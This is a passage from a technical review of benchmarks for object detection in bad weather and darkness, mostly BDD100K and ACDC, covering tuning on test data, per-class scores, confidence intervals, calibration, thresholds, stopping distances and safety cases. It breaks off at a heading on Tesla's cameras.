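Every method has settings that researchers must choose, such as the number of reflections in GIFT. If they choose these by the score on the hard images, the test becomes part of the training, and the four conditions are no longer unseen to them.

Papers on this benchmark have reported scores from their best settings from the start. Wu and Deng's supplement shows how two settings affect their method's score on clear nights. Three values of the first gave 35.8, 36.6 and 36.2, and three values of the second gave 35.4, 36.6 and 35.9. The published score is 36.6, the best of each series. That is only 0.8 points above the Faster R-CNN baseline of 35.8 in the UFR paper, and the worst setting would put the method below the baseline. The UFR paper also compared its own settings on clear nights and fog and adopted the best.

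*GIFT* contradicts itself on whether results in the hard conditions influenced its settings. A footnote states that the researchers used no data from those conditions and had "predefined" all configurations. But the same part of the paper varies the number of reflections from 0 to 8 and the number of adapted blocks from 8 to 24, plots the scores in the four hard conditions, and adopts six reflections and 16 blocks "based on these observations". The researchers may have fixed the settings first and added the comparison later as a check, but then the statement that they based the settings on these observations is wrong.

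The effect is probably small in this case. If nine settings are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of them will look about 0.7 points better than it is. GIFT leads Cauvis by 1.9 points and the frozen backbone by 5.3. Picking the best score in the same way could account for most of a claimed one-point gain.

The obvious remedy is to choose settings using only daytime images, as *FOUND* (2025) does. However, the UFR paper's experiments show that this can favor a version that performs worse in other conditions. Altering the training images, without the paper's other additions, gave scores of 60.4 by day, 38.6 on clear nights and 36.1 in fog, while the full method gave 58.6, 40.8 and 39.6. Choosing by the daytime score alone would have selected the first version, which was 2.2 points worse on clear nights and 3.5 points worse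 in fog.

The benchmark does not use BDD100K's 3,284 labelled daytime images tagged "snowy", which come from the same phones and country as the training images. A researcher could choose settings on these and leave the night, rain and fog images untouched until the end. The final scores would then not be biased by tuning on the test conditions. The chosen settings would not always be the best ones, because daytime snow is a mild test and may favour different settings than darkness does.

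### Other tests made from BDD100K

BDD100K also supplies images for testing segmentation. In *Contrastive Model Adaptation for Cross-Condition Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, Brüggemann, Sakaridis and colleagues (2023) collected 922 images from BDD100K and three other datasets, with 121 in fog, 225 in rain, 276 in snow and 300 at night. They used this collection, called ACG, to check whether a network adapted to ACDC's Swiss streets also improves elsewhere. Künzel and colleagues' network kept its gain outside Switzerland on these images. ACG is more varied than the Diverse Weather Dataset and consists of real photographs, but 121 foggy images from several cameras are too few to show small differences between networks.

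Another reuse tests whether a network can detect objects that it has never learned. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, removed every image with a motorcycle or a train from BDD100K's segmentation training data and kept those images for testing. A good network should have low confidence in its labels for the motorcycle and train pixels. With the usual measure of confidence, a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar pixels also flagged 24.5% of the ordinary ones. Using the network's raw scores, before they are converted to probabilities, cut this to 14.0%. That is still far too many false alarms for a car, since unfamiliar objects fill only a tiny part of most images.

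The reuse of BDD100K that drew the most public attention concerned skin tone, not weather. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) tested whether detectors find pedestrians with dark skin as reliably as those with light skin. BDD100K has no skin-tone labels, so they had crowd workers sort sufficiently large images of pedestrians into two groups on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step dermatological scale of skin types. Detectors were on average about five points less accurate for the darker group.

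The researchers then looked for other differences between the groups that could explain the gap, a check that weather tests also need. Pedestrians in the darker group might have appeared more often at night or behind parked cars. The gap remained when the researchers split the results by time of day and left out partly hidden people. The training images contained more than three times as many people from the lighter group. Giving the rarer group more weight during training narrowed the gap, which suggests the imbalance was part of the cause.

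The main objection to the audit was that neither the detectors nor the training data came from a car maker. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, replied in 2019 that testing the manufacturers' own models would be better, but that because they don't release them, such papers are still useful evidence of a real risk. Her reply defends the audit as a warning, but the five-point gap on phone images is still not an estimate for any car on the road.

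Later work supports part of the finding. *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on several datasets, including BDD100K, and reported a detection gap of 7.5% between light-skinned and dark-skinned pedestrians. The gap between adults and children was almost 20%, and a revised version of the paper emphasized age. Children are shorter, so they cover fewer pixels at the same distance, and these detectors fail most often on small objects.

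## Scoring a result: one study worked through

One recent study combines rare classes, relative drops and single training runs, all of which make weather scores hard to interpret. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (November 2026), Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on the fog, rain, snow and night images of ACDC. They kept four classes: car, bus, truck and person.

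The detectors were a small YOLO model (YOLOv8n), two medium ones (YOLOv8m and YOLO11m), Faster R-CNN and DETR, the original transformer detector. The team trained each for 100 epochs (passes through the 12,424 training images) with the same optimiser and learning rate. They then measured mAP50 on 3,563 other clear BDD100K images and, without adaptation, on ACDC.

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Mean of the four | Robustness index |
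|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 60.8 | 42.5 | 46.1 | 25.6 | 43.7 | 0.73 |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 66.9 | 50.5 | 51.4 | 31.6 | 50.1 | 0.75 |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 68.8 | 51.7 | 51.6 | 31.7 | 50.9 | 0.75 |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 60.0 | 45.2 | 47.0 | 27.8 | 45.0 | 0.80 |
| DETR | 28.0 | 27.1 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 10.4 | 19.2 | 0.69 |

The score of the best detector, YOLO11m, falls from 68.2 to 31.7 at night, a relative drop of 53.6%, but does not fall in fog. The robustness index in the last column is the mean score under the four hard conditions divided by the clear score.

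The study's clear strengths are that it tests on real photographs, uses no bad-weather images in training, and reports the number of objects, precision, recall and AP for every class in every condition, where many papers give only the mean. The finding that night is the hardest condition also looks solid, because it holds for all five detectors and for the two classes with plenty of objects. At night, cars lose 22% to 34% of their AP and people lose 35% to 49%.

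### Half the score from 79 objects

The night set contains 2,908 labelled objects. Only 57 are buses and 22 are trucks, but mAP weights every class equally, so these 79 objects determine half of the score. They account for almost three quarters of YOLO11m's drop.

| Class | Objects, clear | Objects, night | AP, clear | AP, night | Share of the drop in mAP50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 39,711 | 2,000 | 83.1 | 65.2 | 12% |
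| Person | 4,242 | 829 | 63.9 | 41.8 | 15% |
| Bus | 754 | 57 | 62.3 | 13.9 | 33% |
| Truck | 2,205 | 22 | 63.4 | 5.7 | 39% |

The alternative is to weight each class by its number of objects:

weighted score = Σ (objects in class × AP of class) / Σ (objects in class)

This gives YOLO11m 80.1 on clear images and 57.0 at night, a drop of 29% instead of 54%. Part of this drop comes from a change in the mix of objects. People are harder to detect than cars, and they make up 9% of the objects in the clear set and 29% at night. Weighting both scores by the clear set's mix of objects gives a drop of 26%. Averaging only cars and people, with equal weight, gives 27%.

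The equal-weight mean shows how well the detector handles different kinds of object. It suits a developer looking for weak classes, provided each class has enough objects to measure. The weighted mean shows how well the detector handles a typical labelled object, usually a car, and can hide failure on a smaller class. If YOLO11m found no pedestrians at all on the clear images, its weighted score would fall only from 80 to 74. Neither mean measures danger, because missing a pedestrian and missing a parked car have different consequences.

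The headline figure of 53.6% is therefore calculated correctly, but it mostly describes buses and trucks. Reading it as "the detector loses half its ability at night" greatly overestimates the loss for cars and people.

### How much 22 trucks can show

All three YOLO models have a truck recall of 0.2273 at night, or 5 trucks out of 22. The 95% Wilson confidence interval, which works for small samples, runs from 10% to 43%, so the result is compatible with a detector that finds one truck in ten or one that finds four in ten. That all three models agree adds little evidence, since they ran on the same images and probably found the same five trucks.

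Intervals for Faster R-CNN at night show how quickly the uncertainty shrinks as the number of objects grows.

| Class | Found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 9 of 22 | 41% | 23 to 61% |
| Bus | 14 of 57 | 25% | 15 to 37% |
| Person | 323 of 829 | 39% | 36 to 42% |
| Car | 1,370 of 2,000 | 69% | 66 to 71% |

Faster R-CNN seems to find almost twice as many trucks as the YOLO models, but the two recall intervals overlap widely. As a rule of thumb, a class needs about 100 objects for an interval of ±10 points of recall and about 400 for ±5.

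Better training for night might not have fixed the truck score either. In *ACDC*, a segmentation network trained only on night images reached an IoU of 8.3 for trucks at night, while networks trained and tested on each of the other conditions reached 62 to 69. If the public night images contain only the 22 trucks that Mahin and colleagues counted, that network had very few trucks to learn from, and its low score reflects the dataset as much as the darkness.

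AP has no simple formula for its confidence interval, so testers usually estimate one by bootstrapping. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026), which proposes a procedure for evaluating AI products, describes the standard version. The tester draws n images at random with replacement from a test set of n images, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The tester then computes the score on this new set and repeats both steps 1,000 times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

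Confidence intervals for driving data should come from resampling whole recordings or videos instead of single images. Images from one drive share streets, rain and dirt on the lens. In ACDC, two images from one recording may be only 50 metres or 20 seconds apart, so both can show the same parked truck. Resampling single images treats them as independent evidence and makes the interval too narrow.

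A standard approximation shows by how much. If each recording supplies m images and the results of two images from the same recording have a correlation of ρ, the test set is worth

effective number of images = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose 500 night images come from 10 drives and ρ is 0.1. The divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 500 images carry about as much information as 85 independent ones, and the corrected interval is about 2.4 times as wide as the naive one. Even that interval is rough with so few drives. BDD100K is much better in this respect because its images come from tens of thousands of rides.

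Rare classes can also be missing from a bootstrap sample. If all the trucks appeared in 2 of 10 drives, about one sample in nine would contain no truck, leaving the truck AP undefined. The tester has to decide beforehand how to handle this, for example by leaving trucks out of the mean and reporting them as a count.

To compare two detectors, the tester should score both on the same draws and look at the interval of the difference. A draw with many hard images lowers both scores, and subtracting one from the other cancels most of that effect. *SNAP-UQ* (2025), a study of uncertainty estimates for very small devices, uses this paired method and repeats the whole procedure for several training seeds. For the drop from clear to night, where the images come from different datasets, the tester draws from each set separately.

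Bootstrapping the test set does not measure how much scores would vary between training runs. Mahin and colleagues fixed the random seed at 42 for every detector, which makes their experiment repeatable but leaves that variation unknown. The 0.8-point difference between the average hard scores of YOLO11m and YOLOv8m could easily be due to chance.

### Two ways to hide a difference

Faster R-CNN has the highest robustness index, 0.80, and Mahin and colleagues conclude that it preserves its performance best across conditions, which is correct as a statement about ratios. But YOLO11m scores higher in clear weather, fog, rain, snow and darkness, and averages 50.9 over the four hard conditions, against 45.0 for Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN leads in two of the 16 combinations of class and condition, buses in snow (68 objects) and trucks at night (22 objects).

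The two medium YOLO models show the same effect on a smaller scale. They perform almost equally at night, but YOLO11m is slightly better in clear weather, so its relative drop is larger (53.6% against 52.8%). By this measure, a detector that improves only in clear weather looks less robust, even though it performs no worse at night.

The index also has verbal grades. A value from 0.80 to 0.89 is "moderately robust" and one from 0.70 to 0.79 is "moderately weak". The paper gives no reason for these limits, and Pettersen and Zhu note that there is no standardised measure to take them from.

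The study's other measure, the drop for each condition, has a rule that sets negative drops to zero:

drop = max(0, (clear score − weather score) / clear score × 100)

Under this rule, YOLO11m and Faster R-CNN both have a published drop of 0.00% in fog, although their scores rose. YOLO11m went from 68.2 to 68.8, and Faster R-CNN went from 55.9 to 60.0, a gain of 7%. The robustness index has no such rule, so the gain in fog raises Faster R-CNN's index. If the index capped the fog score at the clear score too, Faster R-CNN's index would be 0.79 and its grade "moderately weak".

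Fog does not make cars easier to see, so a rise suggests that the two test sets differ in more than weather. Traffic is one difference, with 11 labelled cars in each clear BDD100K image and 4 in each foggy ACDC image. Fewer cars usually means less overlap and fewer distant cars, which could offset the harm from fog. The images also come from different countries and cameras. Mahin and colleagues write that their design isolates the loss caused "solely" by environmental shift, but the fog result contradicts this. ACDC's own labelled clear images would have given a cleaner baseline.

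YOLO11m loses 6.5 points on people in fog and gains 7.1 on buses. The fog set contains 238 people and 23 buses, but the mean weights both classes equally, so the gain on buses cancels the loss on people. A reader who sees only "0.00%" would not learn that pedestrians became harder to find or that the comparison has a flaw.

The unknown differences may also affect the results for rain, snow and darkness. Sparser traffic could make the drops in score look too small, while the change of country and camera could make them look too large. The published numbers are not enough to tell which effect is stronger.

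### Images that do not add up

The study lists 1,661 labeled rain images, but ACDC has only 1,000 rain images, and the labels for 500 of those are withheld for its benchmark. The study's other counts are close to the public totals, with 490 of 500 fog images, 496 of 500 snow images and 487 of 506 night images.

The object counts support the same conclusion. *ACDC* reports about 10,400 vehicles in the public training and validation images across all four conditions. Mahin and colleagues' fog, snow and night sets account for 7,249 cars, buses and trucks, which leaves about 3,150 for rain, but their rain set has 7,950.

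The paper doesn't explain the surplus. If the extra images are copies of real rain images, the rain score is roughly right but rests on less evidence than it seems to. If they are clear images that ended up in the wrong folder, the reported drop in score for rain is too small. Until someone settles this, the rain column is the least reliable in the table, even though it has the most images.

The source of the clear test images is also uncertain. BDD100K has 14,218 publicly labelled images tagged both "clear" and "daytime". The study's training and validation sets use 14,181 of them, leaving only 37, far fewer than the 3,563 images in the clear test set. Those 3,563 images are probably from BDD100K's official test set, because they equal 17.8% of its 20,000 images, and clear daytime images make up 17.6% of BDD100K's validation set. But the official test labels are not public, and the paper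 doesn't say how the team obtained them. The study measures every relative drop against the score on these clear images, so if some of them came from the training set instead, all the drops would be too large.

### A weak baseline

DETR scores 28.0 on clear images, less than half of what the medium YOLO models reach. Mahin and colleagues interpret its low robustness index as a sign that the transformer detector is more sensitive to weather. More likely, this DETR never learned the task properly. Cherukuri and colleagues' Deformable DETR scored 63.9 by day on BDD100K, more than any of their YOLO models.

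Training all five detectors with the same settings may be responsible, because settings that suit one design can severely weaken another. Transformers, for example, usually need a smaller learning rate than the 0.001 used here. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) measured such effects on Cityscapes. Earlier papers had trained Deformable DETR there with settings meant for COCO, a dataset about 40 times as large. With training four times as long and larger images, its AP rose from 26.8 to 36.1, and its calibration error, which measures how unreliable its confidence scores are, fell from 13.8 to 2.9. On both measures, the retrained baseline beat the method that the earlier papers had proposed.

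DETR loses more at night than the other detectors (63%), and the loss may be real, but a model this weak is poor evidence about transformers in general. A tester can catch a weak model by comparing each detector's clear-weather score with published results before running any weather test.

### Can the confidence scores be trusted?

Mahin and colleagues also checked whether the detectors' confidence scores match how often their boxes are right. In a calibrated detector, about 80% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors on unfamiliar data, explains that calibration often breaks when the data change, which can leave a model overconfident or underconfident.

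The study measures this with the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts all boxes into M bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct boxes:

ECE = Σ (boxes in bin / all boxes) × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a detector outputs 100 boxes. Sixty have an average confidence of 0.90, and 45 of them (75%) are correct. Forty have an average confidence of 0.30, and 14 of them (35%) are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. ECE uses only the size of each gap, so it doesn't show that this detector is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second.

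| ECE | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 |

The two other YOLO models have errors as low as YOLO11m's. Mahin and colleagues conclude that the YOLO detectors' confidence remains reliable in bad weather. The table seems to support this, but it is suspicious that YOLO11m is better calibrated at night than on the clear days it was trained on.

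*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes a weakness that could produce this. Detectors output many boxes with a confidence near zero, and these boxes dominate the average. Suppose a detector outputs 10,000 boxes in the dark. Nine thousand have a confidence of about 0.01, and about 1% of them are correct, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is about zero. The other 1,000 have an average confidence of 0.80, but only half are correct, a gap of 0.30. The ECE is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03, which looks excellent, but a car that acts only on the confident boxes would be relying on confidences that are, on average, 0.30 too high.

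The comparison between detectors has the same problem. The paper doesn't state which boxes it counted for each detector, so the ranking means little. DETR's precision for cars at night is 18%. If its ECE of 0.58 covers the same boxes, their average confidence must be about 0.76, so the calculation probably included only fairly confident boxes. The YOLO figures look more like an average over everything the network produced.

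Kuzucu and colleagues found that even using the same confidence threshold for all detectors can mislead. One detector they tested on COCO had the highest calibration error of all at a threshold of 0.30 and the lowest at 0.70. They recommend choosing a suitable threshold for each detector and measuring both accuracy and calibration on the boxes that score above it. Post-processing also affects calibration. According to *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022), Faster R-CNN's class scores are underconfident before post-processing and overconfident after it.

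Lane reports that, even with the better estimators, detecting a calibration error of 10% takes at least 500 samples and detecting one of 2% takes 10,000. The YOLO errors are all about 1 to 2%, so their order may be due to chance.

No version of ECE counts the objects a detector misses, because a missed object has no box and so no confidence score. YOLO11m misses 64% of the labelled people at night while its ECE is 0.014. A low ECE means at most that the confidence scores on the boxes it draws match how often those boxes are correct.

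### The threshold behind the score

A car's software acts only on the boxes above a chosen confidence threshold, which corresponds to one point on the precision–recall curve. Because mAP summarizes the whole curve, detectors with the same mAP can behave very differently on the road.

Mahin and colleagues' tables allow an estimate of each detector's false alarms. At night, Faster R-CNN found 1,370 of the 2,000 cars with a precision of 18%, which means about 6,200 false alarms, or 13 per image. YOLO11m found 1,204 cars with a precision of 69%, or about 550 false alarms, one per image. Faster R-CNN's higher recall may be due only to a lower confidence threshold. Comparing the two detectors' recall at the same number of false alarms per image would settle this.

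Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested a COCO-trained YOLOv8x detector on BDD100K with a fixed threshold. They chose the threshold on clear days so that the detector missed at most 20% of the objects in an average image. At night, with the same threshold, it missed between 28% and 36%, depending on the weather.

They then set a separate threshold for each condition with conformal risk control, a method that corrects for the size of the sample used to set it. The rule picks the highest threshold for which

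n/(n + 1) × (average share missed) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.20

where n is the number of images available for setting it. With 1,000 images, the measured share of misses may reach 19.9%. With the 13 foggy images in BDD100K's validation set, it may reach only 13.8%, so the detector has to raise more false alarms to make up for the scarce data. The guarantee holds on average, for images drawn from the same conditions as those used to set the threshold.

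The separate thresholds brought the miss rate at night back to 20%, but they produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for any driving software to work with. This detector therefore has no usable threshold at which it misses only a fifth of the objects after dark, a more concrete description of the night problem than any mAP score. Some of the false alarms may be real objects that annotators overlooked in the dark, so the true number is probably somewhat lower.

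Taylor and colleagues also show how calibration and thresholds are connected. Suppose a developer accepts λ false alarms to avoid one miss, and a box has a probability p of being a real object. Keeping the box risks a false alarm with probability 1 − p. Deleting it risks a miss with probability p, which counts λ times as much. It pays to keep the box if λp ≥ 1 − p, or

p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

For λ = 4, the threshold is 0.20. If the detector is overconfident at night and the boxes it scores at 0.20 are real only 5% of the time, the rule keeps boxes that are 19 times as likely to be false as real, although the developer's limit was 4 times.

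A tester who wants a single number at a fixed threshold can use the localisation-recall-precision error (LRP), which Kuzucu and colleagues use for accuracy:

LRP = (false alarms + misses + sum of position errors) / (false alarms + misses + correct boxes)

LRP adds a position error between 0 and 1 for each correct box and 1 for each miss or false alarm, then divides the sum by the total number of correct boxes, misses and false alarms. Lower scores are better. With 7 correct boxes that have a position error of 0.3 each, 3 misses and 2 false alarms, the LRP is (2 + 3 + 2.1) / 12 = 0.59. Unlike AP, which is highest when the detector outputs as many boxes as possible, LRP gets worse when the threshold is too low.

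### What to report

1. **Counts and origins.** For each condition, give the number of recordings, images and objects per class, and the official split the images come from. Compare the totals with the dataset's own documentation. A rain set of 1,661 images from a dataset with 1,000 would not survive this step.

2. **Scores per class, then the mean.** Set a minimum number of objects before testing and leave smaller classes out of the mean in every condition, including the clear one. Report them as counts, such as "5 of 22 trucks".

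3. **The clear score, the hard score and the signed drop.** A negative drop is a finding. It usually calls for a comparison of traffic density, object size and cameras between the two sets.

4. **A baseline from the same dataset as the hard images**, where labelled clear images exist.

5. **Intervals from resampling by recording**, with the same draws for all detectors. Train each detector at least three times with different seeds if the conclusion is about which detector or method is better. For a claim about one finished model, the interval from the test images is enough.

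6. **The training recipe for each detector, and a check that it worked.** Put each clear score next to a published score for the same detector and explain any large shortfall. Tuning each detector with equal effort is fairer than giving all of them the same settings.

7. **Misses and false alarms per image at a stated threshold.** Choose the threshold on clear images and keep it for the hard ones, because a car that doesn't recognise the weather will do the same.

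8. **For calibration, which boxes entered the calculation**, how many there were in each bin, and whether the detector was over- or underconfident. A plot of the share of correct boxes against confidence shows all of this better than the ECE, and the number of missed objects belongs next to it.

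## What a benchmark score says about a car on the road

The scores discussed so far measure how well a detector draws boxes on single images. A car gets about 30 images a second from each camera, may also have radar or lidar, and can slow down when it is unsure what lies ahead. The detector's score can therefore underestimate or overestimate how safe the car is.

In ACDC's night images, Mahin and colleagues' YOLO11m missed 64% of the labelled people. Suppose a car captures ten frames of a pedestrian before it has to brake. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all ten frames would be 0.64¹⁰, or about 1%. If the detector always missed people in dark coats and never missed anyone else, extra frames wouldn't help. Real misses fall somewhere between these two cases, and a score on single images can't show where, because it doesn't measure whether the detector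 misses the same people in frame after frame.

False alarms also add up over time. One per image means 30 per second, and a car can't brake for all of them. Driving software therefore usually follows objects from frame to frame and ignores a box until it has appeared several times. This removes most flickering false alarms but delays the reaction to a real pedestrian. Waiting for five frames takes a sixth of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.3 metres.

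### How far ahead the car must see a pedestrian

A car that travels at speed v and starts to brake after a delay t needs a distance of

d = v t + v² / (2 μ g)

to stop, where μ is the friction between tyres and road and g is 9.81 m/s². At 50 km/h, v is 13.9 metres per second. The table assumes a delay of one second, which covers the network's computation, the confirmation over several frames and the build-up of brake pressure. The friction values are typical assumptions, and good tyres on wet asphalt can do better. The last column gives the height of a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall at that distance, for a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

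| Road | μ | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total | Pedestrian in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.7 | 13.9 m | 14.0 m | 27.9 m | 61 pixels |
| Wet | 0.4 | 13.9 m | 24.6 m | 38.5 m | 44 pixels |
| Packed snow | 0.2 | 13.9 m | 49.2 m | 63.1 m | 27 pixels |

Rain makes the pedestrian harder to detect and also requires the car to detect them from farther away. A car that detects the pedestrian at 27.9 metres, early enough to stop on a dry road, hits them at about 33 km/h on a wet one.

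At 38.5 metres the pedestrian's box is roughly 44 by 16 pixels, which counts as small in COCO's scheme. Darkness hurts detection of small objects most, as Yu and colleagues showed with their daytime detector. A mean over all sizes includes many close cars that are easy to find and distant ones that don't matter yet at this speed.

Without braking, the car would cover the 38.5 metres in 2.8 seconds, in which time a person walks about 4 metres. A pedestrian who is about to step in front of the car may therefore still be on the pavement when the car has to react. The detector has to find them there, and other software has to predict that they will cross.

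*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) applies the same idea to a stop sign partly hidden by a person. It plots the detector's confidence against distance and checks whether the confidence is at least 0.75 at the stopping distance, which it gives as 19 metres at 25 mph (40 km/h). The formula above gives 20 metres on a dry road. In a run at 10 mph, the confidence started high but did not stay there, which an average over all frames could easily hide.

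### Perception Characteristics Distance

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, propose a score in metres. They recorded a red sedan and a dummy pedestrian on the Virginia Smart Roads, a test track with rain-making towers. The 1,231 images show the targets 4 to 250 metres away on a clear day, on a rainy day, and on a rainy night with and without street lights. No images were taken on a clear night, so the results can't separate the effect of darkness from that of rain at night.

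For each image, they take the detector's most confident box of the right class and multiply its confidence by its IoU with the true box. A box with a confidence of 0.8 and an IoU of 0.75 scores 0.60. The score tends to fall with distance, but it also jumps from one image to the next. Jiang and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve to the mean and estimate the spread separately for each stretch of distances where it is roughly constant. The Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD) is

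PCD = max{x : P(y > y_thres) > p_thres}

It is the farthest distance x at which the score y has more than a required probability of exceeding a quality threshold. Suppose the scores at 30 metres have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.20. If they follow a bell curve, as the method assumes, 69% of them exceed a threshold of 0.50. The detector passes at 30 metres if the required probability is 0.5 and fails if it is 0.9.

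Setting the probability threshold to 0.5 defeats much of the method's purpose. Half of a bell curve lies above its mean, so the spread no longer affects the result. Yet Jiang and colleagues use 0.5 for both thresholds when they illustrate a "safety envelope" within which a car can trust its detector. At the edge of such an envelope, the detector misses the quality threshold in about half of the images. The formula also picks the farthest distance that passes, even if a nearer one fails. A detector that is unreliable between 20 and 25 metres but reliable again at 40 would have a PCD of 40 metres.

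Jiang and colleagues compare detectors by their aPCD, the average PCD over many combinations of the two thresholds. They tested five detectors without training on driving images. The supplement to *Perception Characteristics Distance* has the full results. Each cell below gives the aPCD in metres, first for the car and then for the pedestrian.

| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, street lights |
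|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 / 25.3 | 57.2 / 18.7 | 3.8 / 4.6 | 4.8 / 4.1 |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 / 22.4 | 86.6 / 12.6 | 29.6 / 14.1 | 34.3 / 10.2 |
| DyHead | 71.0 / 22.4 | 66.0 / 20.8 | 21.5 / 10.1 | 37.1 / 5.5 |
| YOLOX | 73.1 / 13.5 | 52.4 / 8.0 | 23.8 / 6.0 | 32.2 / 3.0 |
| GLIP | 60.2 / 27.4 | 42.6 / 34.5 | 37.3 / 24.2 | 34.3 / 13.6 |

Deformable DETR has the longest distance for cars on a clear day and the shortest on a rainy night, while GLIP goes from last to first. A developer who chose a detector using clear-day images would have picked the worst one for rainy nights.

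Street lights increased the detection distance for the car with four of the five detectors, but reduced it for the pedestrian dummy with all five. The dummy's clothing may be the reason. It wore a plastic poncho to protect it from the water, and according to the supplement, the poncho produced a "halo" that made it easier to see. The halo may have stood out less under the lamps. Either way, a person in a dark coat would probably be harder to detect than this dummy.

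In 11 of the 16 experiments, which also covered instance segmentation, aPCD largely agreed with the usual scores. One of the clearest exceptions is the car on a rainy night, where DyHead has the higher AP at an IoU of 0.50 (36.2 against 28.8) but GLIP has the longer aPCD (37.3 metres against 21.5). Jiang and colleagues attribute this to GLIP's higher and steadier scores, and to its shorter stretch of complete failure at long range. In a much weaker example, the pedestrian by day, the segmentation network Mask2Former has an aPCD of 23.5 metres against 23.4 for ConvNeXt-V2.

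The ranking may also change because aPCD depends directly on how high a detector's confidence values are, whereas AP depends only on their order. For a score that falls steadily with distance, averaging the PCD over the thresholds gives nearly the same result as multiplying the mean score by the range of distances. On the clear day, Deformable DETR's mean score for the car is 0.487 and the farthest image is at 214 metres, which gives 104 metres, against a published aPCD of 104.9. The match is close for most detectors by day and looser at night. A detector that finds the car just as far away but gives every box half the confidence would therefore have about half the aPCD. Calibration error, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, is thus a problem here too.

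On the rainy night, all five segmentation networks have an AP of zero for the pedestrian, even for large outlines close to the car, while two of the five detectors have an AP of 88 for large boxes around the same pedestrian. A fault in the labelled outlines would explain this better than all five networks completely missing the pedestrian at 5 metres.

A distance is still more useful than an AP because a tester can convert it into a speed. Solving the stopping formula for v gives

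v = μ g (√(t² + 2d / (μ g)) − t)

If GLIP's 24.2 metres were a reliable detection distance, a car on a wet road could drive at up to 37 km/h and still stop in time. With Grounding DINO's 14.1 metres, the limit would be 26 km/h. These speeds only illustrate the method, since aPCD is an average over thresholds and a car maker would train its own detector. A tester should fix the two thresholds in advance, with a required probability well above 0.5, and report the PCD at those thresholds.

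### Operational design domain

If a car cannot detect objects far enough ahead for its speed in bad weather, it can slow down, or its makers can keep it off the road in such weather. The operational design domain (ODD) sets these limits by describing the roads, weather, light and traffic that an automated driving system is designed for. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, provides a common structure for writing an ODD, with separate headings for scenery, environmental conditions and moving road users. An ODD might cover city streets up to 50 km/h, by day and on lit streets at night, with visibility of at least 150 metres and no snow on the road.

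An ODD needs physical limits, but driving datasets rarely record the quantities needed to set them. BDD100K's tags give no rain rate, light level or visibility in metres, so nobody can tell from a score on its "rainy" images at what rain rate the car should stop. The rain rate is unclear even in the track data. Jiang and colleagues give it as 64 millimetres per hour, but the supplement gives 20 and 40. Rain rate also doesn't fully describe rain, because two showers with the same rate can have drops of different sizes, which scatter light differently.

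ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise even when nothing in the car is broken. A camera may work as designed and still not show a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard calls the circumstances that set off such a failure triggering conditions. Developers have to look for them systematically, judge the risk from each, change the system or restrict its use where the risk is too high, and then test the result. They also have to argue that the remaining risk from situations nobody thought of is acceptably low. This usually takes a lot of driving, because a test built from known conditions can't contain the unknown ones.

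### What a dataset can prove in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Results on a dataset like BDD100K can support some of a safety case's claims.

| Claim | Support from a dataset of single images |
|---|---|
| The new detector is no worse at night than the old one | Good, with both on the same images and an interval for the difference |
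| Rain at night is a triggering condition for missed pedestrians | Good, if inspection confirms that the labels and tags are right |
| The detector finds 95% of pedestrians at 38.5 metres in heavy rain | Only if the images come from the car's own camera and record distance and rain rate |
| The car recognises when its cameras can no longer see | Weak, because the warning has to come in time |
| Radar makes up for the camera's misses | None without radar recordings of the same scenes |
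| The car misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians | None at the size of current condition subsets |

As a rule of thumb, a detector that makes no mistakes in n independent cases may still have a true error rate as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians therefore takes about 30,000 pedestrians without a miss. BDD100K's validation images show 2,813 people on city streets at night. Even a perfect result on them, which no published detector comes close to, would only put the miss rate below about 1 in 940.

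Finding evidence against a claim takes much less data than supporting it. If a detector misses half of the clearly visible pedestrians in a hundred wet night images from the car's own camera, a developer can't claim that it handles wet nights, and a larger dataset won't change that. Tracking or another sensor might make up for the misses, but that would need its own test.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

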